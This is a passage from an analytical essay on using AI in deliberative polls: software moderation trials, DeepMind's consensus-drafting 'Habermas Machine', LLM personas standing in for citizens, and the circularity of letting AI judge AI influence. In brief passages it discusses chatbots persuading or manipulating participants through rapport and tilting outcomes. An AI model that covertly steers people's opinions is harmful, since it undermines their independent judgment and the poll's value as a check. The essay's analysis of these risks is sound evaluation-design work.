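The four-group experiment would need about 1,360 people to deliberate. A standard for AI influence would need results from experiments like this on many questions, and new results whenever the facts changed. Traditional deliberative polls are held too rarely to provide them. Fishkin's centre organised just over 50 in-person events between 1990 and 2017, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, a chapter by the developers of Stanford's online platform.

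A Finnish poll in November 2023 gives an idea of the cost. According to *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024), organisers wrote to 30,000 people two months ahead and ended up with 671 participants. They paid each participant 200 euros, or about 134,000 euros in all. They also held four training sessions for moderators and paid for travel, meals and a hotel for everyone who met in person.

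Software can take over parts of the event, from moderating the small groups to simulating the citizens. Replacing more of the event makes the poll cheaper, but the result reflects the public less.

### Moderation by software

Stanford's platform, which hosted more than 30,000 people between 2018 and 2025, has no AI character acting as moderator. Groups of 8 to 15 people meet by browser video, and the software mutes everyone until they click a button to speak. Each speaker gets 45 seconds before the next person in a visible queue takes over, though anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts the whole group, and it privately prompts anyone who has been silent for about three minutes. The group votes on when to move to the next proposal, but the software usually moves it on anyway once a discussion runs 20 percent over its time.

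Most of the automated moderation follows fixed rules. AI transcribes the discussion, flags abusive language and tracks which expert-vetted arguments the group has neglected, so that a prompt can mention one. When the software flags a remark as abusive, it polls the rest of the group and passes the result to a human supervisor, who decides what to do. After the discussion, AI can condense the groups' questions into a shortlist for the expert panel.

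AI moderation saves a great deal of labour. Without it, human moderators would have had to cover all 1,736 hours of small-group discussion, in 19 languages, in the 2022 poll with Meta.

The best test of whether automated moderation changes the results is the Finnish poll, the Citizens' Parliament. Researchers randomly assigned 237 people to Stanford's automated platform, 234 to video calls with a human moderator and 200 to face-to-face groups in Helsinki. Everyone had the same booklet and could question experts on each topic, including advocates on both sides. They discussed four citizens' initiatives, on supervised rooms for drug users, legal cannabis, lower fuel taxes and the abolition of a diesel tax.

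Across all three formats, average support for legalising cannabis rose from 4.1 to 5.3 on a 0–10 scale, and support for abolishing the diesel tax fell from 6.1 to 4.9. The share of correct answers on a factual quiz rose from 30 to 56 percent. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund found that opinions moved in the same direction in every format and concluded that the format did not affect the outcome. Opinions changed slightly more in the face-to-face groups than online, according to Samforsk's *annual report 2023* (2024).

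On the automated platform, 83 percent of participants were very or fairly satisfied, compared with 93 percent on video calls with a human moderator and 95 percent face to face. People who met in person also reported a bigger improvement in their understanding of other people's perspectives.

The experiment is good evidence that automated moderation doesn't change the direction in which opinion moves, but it could have missed a sizable difference in how far opinion moved. Under the assumptions used for the four-group experiment, including the adjustment for first answers, a comparison between two of these formats could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.7 points or more, which is over half the size of the shift on cannabis. A trial in Nepal, where discussions on the platform were audio-only, produced mostly the same findings.

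Lovio, in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, quotes Herne as saying that automated moderation is considerably less expensive. But organizers still have to recruit and pay a random sample, write a fair booklet, and find opposing experts.

### AI that drafts the group's conclusion

Some researchers want AI to do more than share out speaking time. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", which a Google DeepMind team ran in Britain in 2023 and published in 2024. It drafts a statement that people who disagree can all endorse. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later assessment from the same company, explain how it works:

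1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best drafts, which the participants then rank for themselves.
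5. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups also ended less divided than they began. Revised statements gave the minority's views somewhat more weight than its share of the group.

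*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) wrongly describes its 5,734 participants as a representative sample of UK residents. The 2,110 people whose answers trained the system were volunteers from a crowd-working site, and too few of them were over 65. The team did replicate its main findings in a separate representative sample.

None of this is an estimate of informed opinion, because participants got no balanced briefing, questioned no experts and never spoke to one another. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the design set aside the quality of participants' information. The system also searches for wording that people will endorse, and a statement everyone endorses would hide the split in opinion that a poll is meant to measure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a related argument by the researcher Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation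 itself.

Scaling up creates further problems. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, with the system merging the tables' statements in stages so that people could check each one. They warn that statements chosen only to win endorsement from very large groups might be short and bland. The system's predictions may also be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, which would give those people less say in which draft wins. One remedy Tessler and colleagues propose is to let participants see and correct the predictions.

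A mediator also doesn't save participants time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf.

### Simulated citizens

The cheapest option is to replace the participants with a language model. Researchers give the model the profile of a citizen, such as a 45-year-old Republican with a college degree, and ask it to answer as that person would. This method takes its answers directly from the model, whereas statistical simulations of informed opinion estimate the effect of knowledge from survey data.

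Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested whether LLM personas respond to information as people do. They built 526 personas from the profiles of participants in America in One Room, using party, age, race, income and nine other traits. Each persona answered the original survey questions, then read the briefing text and answered again without seeing its earlier answers. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for all 526 personas. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 questions for all of them, and three other models answered 20 for 100 personas each.

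The sharpest results came from five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether "those people" were thinking clearly. The table shows the average change on a 0–10 scale, where a positive number is meant to indicate more hostility. In another test, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess.

| | After the policy briefing | After irrelevant articles |
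|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | not tested |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, whereas the real participants had become less hostile. Three models' personas moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and DeepSeek's barely moved. On 12 of 47 policy questions, GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction from the real participants.

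The "five to seven times" figure is probably a big exaggeration. One of the five questions asked whether the other side had good reasons for its views, so a higher score means less hostility, but Wali and Tayyab averaged it in without reversing it. Real participants' scores on that question rose by one point. With the question reversed, real participants' hostility fell by 0.62 and that of Gemini's personas fell by 1.31, about twice as much. The hostility of GPT-5.1's personas still rose, by 0.53.

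Wali and Tayyab conclude from the irrelevant articles that political content triggers GPT-5.1's hostility. They call this "self-sycophancy", meaning that the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. The result for Gemini is at least as worrying. Reading about pasta reduced its personas' hostility by 0.75 points, more than half the reduction from the policy briefing, so much of the briefing's apparent effect didn't come from its policy content.

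The comparison with people is also not quite equal, because the real participants spent a weekend talking to supporters of the other party, which may well have softened their views more than the booklet did. When the researchers added simulated group discussion, GPT-5.1's personas moved the wrong way on one of the five questions, down from four, but Gemini's overshoot grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change by the unreversed measure.

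All five models are now old. Wali and Tayyab ran them in December 2025 and January 2026, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where they could control it. Newer models may not make the same errors.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used several newer models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, and still found large errors. They recreated a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six models, they built 498 simulated citizens from real survey records. The simulated citizens answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows what share of those who took a side wanted to resume construction.

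| | At the start | After the information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% |
| Range across the six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real panel's result, even though every model correctly stated that result when asked directly.

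Most of the agents' movement would have happened without any discussion, although an organiser reading the transcripts would see what looked like people persuading each other. In a separate test on environmental and family policy, between 35 and 50 percent of the agents switched sides over three rounds, and they responded to one another's points more as they went on. But the groups ended up in nearly the same place when each agent could see only its own earlier remarks. In the reactor simulation, too, hearing other agents changed the final share by at most 9 points.

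Jang and colleagues had also switched reasoning off, and their three short rounds left out the experts and moderators of the real three-day session. A simulation without these limits might do better. They think it is more promising to use simulations to generate arguments for people to look at, which could help organisers notice what a booklet has left out, but they had no data to test that.

### The circularity problem

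Even an accurate simulation would be awkward as a standard for judging AI. Suppose a chatbot had talked South Koreans into opposing the two reactors. It would have moved people the wrong way by the real panel's verdict, but it would do well by a verdict simulated with any of the six models, because that verdict would have the same tilt as the chatbot.

Using a different company's model as the judge doesn't solve this, because all six models here ended up on the same side. AI involvement in the poll can add the chatbots' tilt to the poll's shifts. In the earlier formula for *DeliberationBench*, this increases $\mathrm{Var}(t)$, the part of the agreement that comes from a shared bias, so the benchmark score goes up even though the chatbot's influence is no better.

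The risk depends on how much the AI can affect what participants hear and what they conclude. This is a rough ranking:

| Use of AI or software | How a tilt could get in | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking queue and timers | The rules contain no opinions | Very low |
| Flagging abuse for a human to judge | More flags for one side's language | Low |
| Prompting people with vetted arguments | The choice of which argument to mention | Low |
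| Shortlisting questions for experts | Awkward questions dropped or reworded | Moderate |
| Drafting the booklet for experts to vet | Missing arguments | High |
| Talking to participants one to one | Direct persuasion | High |
| Drafting a group statement | The choice of compromise | High if the statement is the result, lower if a private survey is |
| Simulating the citizens | Every answer | Total |

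Speaking rules can still change the result, as the strict rule in the Yale experiment did. But there is no reason to expect a timer to favour the same side as a chatbot, so the timer adds error to the standard without making it circular.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes that AI should support people's reasoning but leave the conclusions to them. That rule is sensible for protecting participants, but too weak for a poll meant to stand in for idealized judgment. People who read an AI-written booklet reach their own conclusions, but the AI's selection of arguments can still influence them.

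One-to-one conversations with a chatbot are probably the riskiest use that still involves real participants. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could teach people about the topic before they meet or coach them in expressing their views, but they warn that the rapport this builds raises the risk of manipulation. Li and colleagues limited the danger by having their chatbot ask neutral questions. If a chatbot explained the issue to every participant before a poll, the poll could hardly be an independent check on how chatbots affect people's opinions.

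Organisers can measure some of these effects by assigning the AI component at random, as the Finnish researchers did with moderation. The two-booklet experiment would also work, with an AI drafting one of the booklets.

There is also a way to use simulated citizens without letting them set the verdict. Organisers would hold a real poll, have a model predict each participant's final answer, and make the same predictions for a much larger random sample of people who weren't invited. The estimate of informed opinion is then

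$$\hat{D} = \bar{D}_S + b\,(\bar{Q}_P - \bar{Q}_S)$$

where $\bar{D}_S$ is the real participants' average after deliberating, $\bar{Q}_S$ is the average prediction for those participants, $\bar{Q}_P$ is the average prediction for the larger sample, and $b$ is a weight that reflects how well the predictions track the real answers. If the participants are a true random sample, the bracket is zero on average however biased the model is, so the model can't pull the result towards its own opinion. It only corrects for the luck of the draw, such as a sample with slightly too many people of the kind who tend to end up in favour.

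If predictions and real answers correlate at $r$, a poll of $n$ people becomes as precise as one of $n/(1-r^2)$. With an $r$ of 0.5, a poll of 300 participants would be as precise as one of 400. With an $r$ of 0.2, it would be as precise as one of about 312, a gain the organisers could match by inviting twelve more people.
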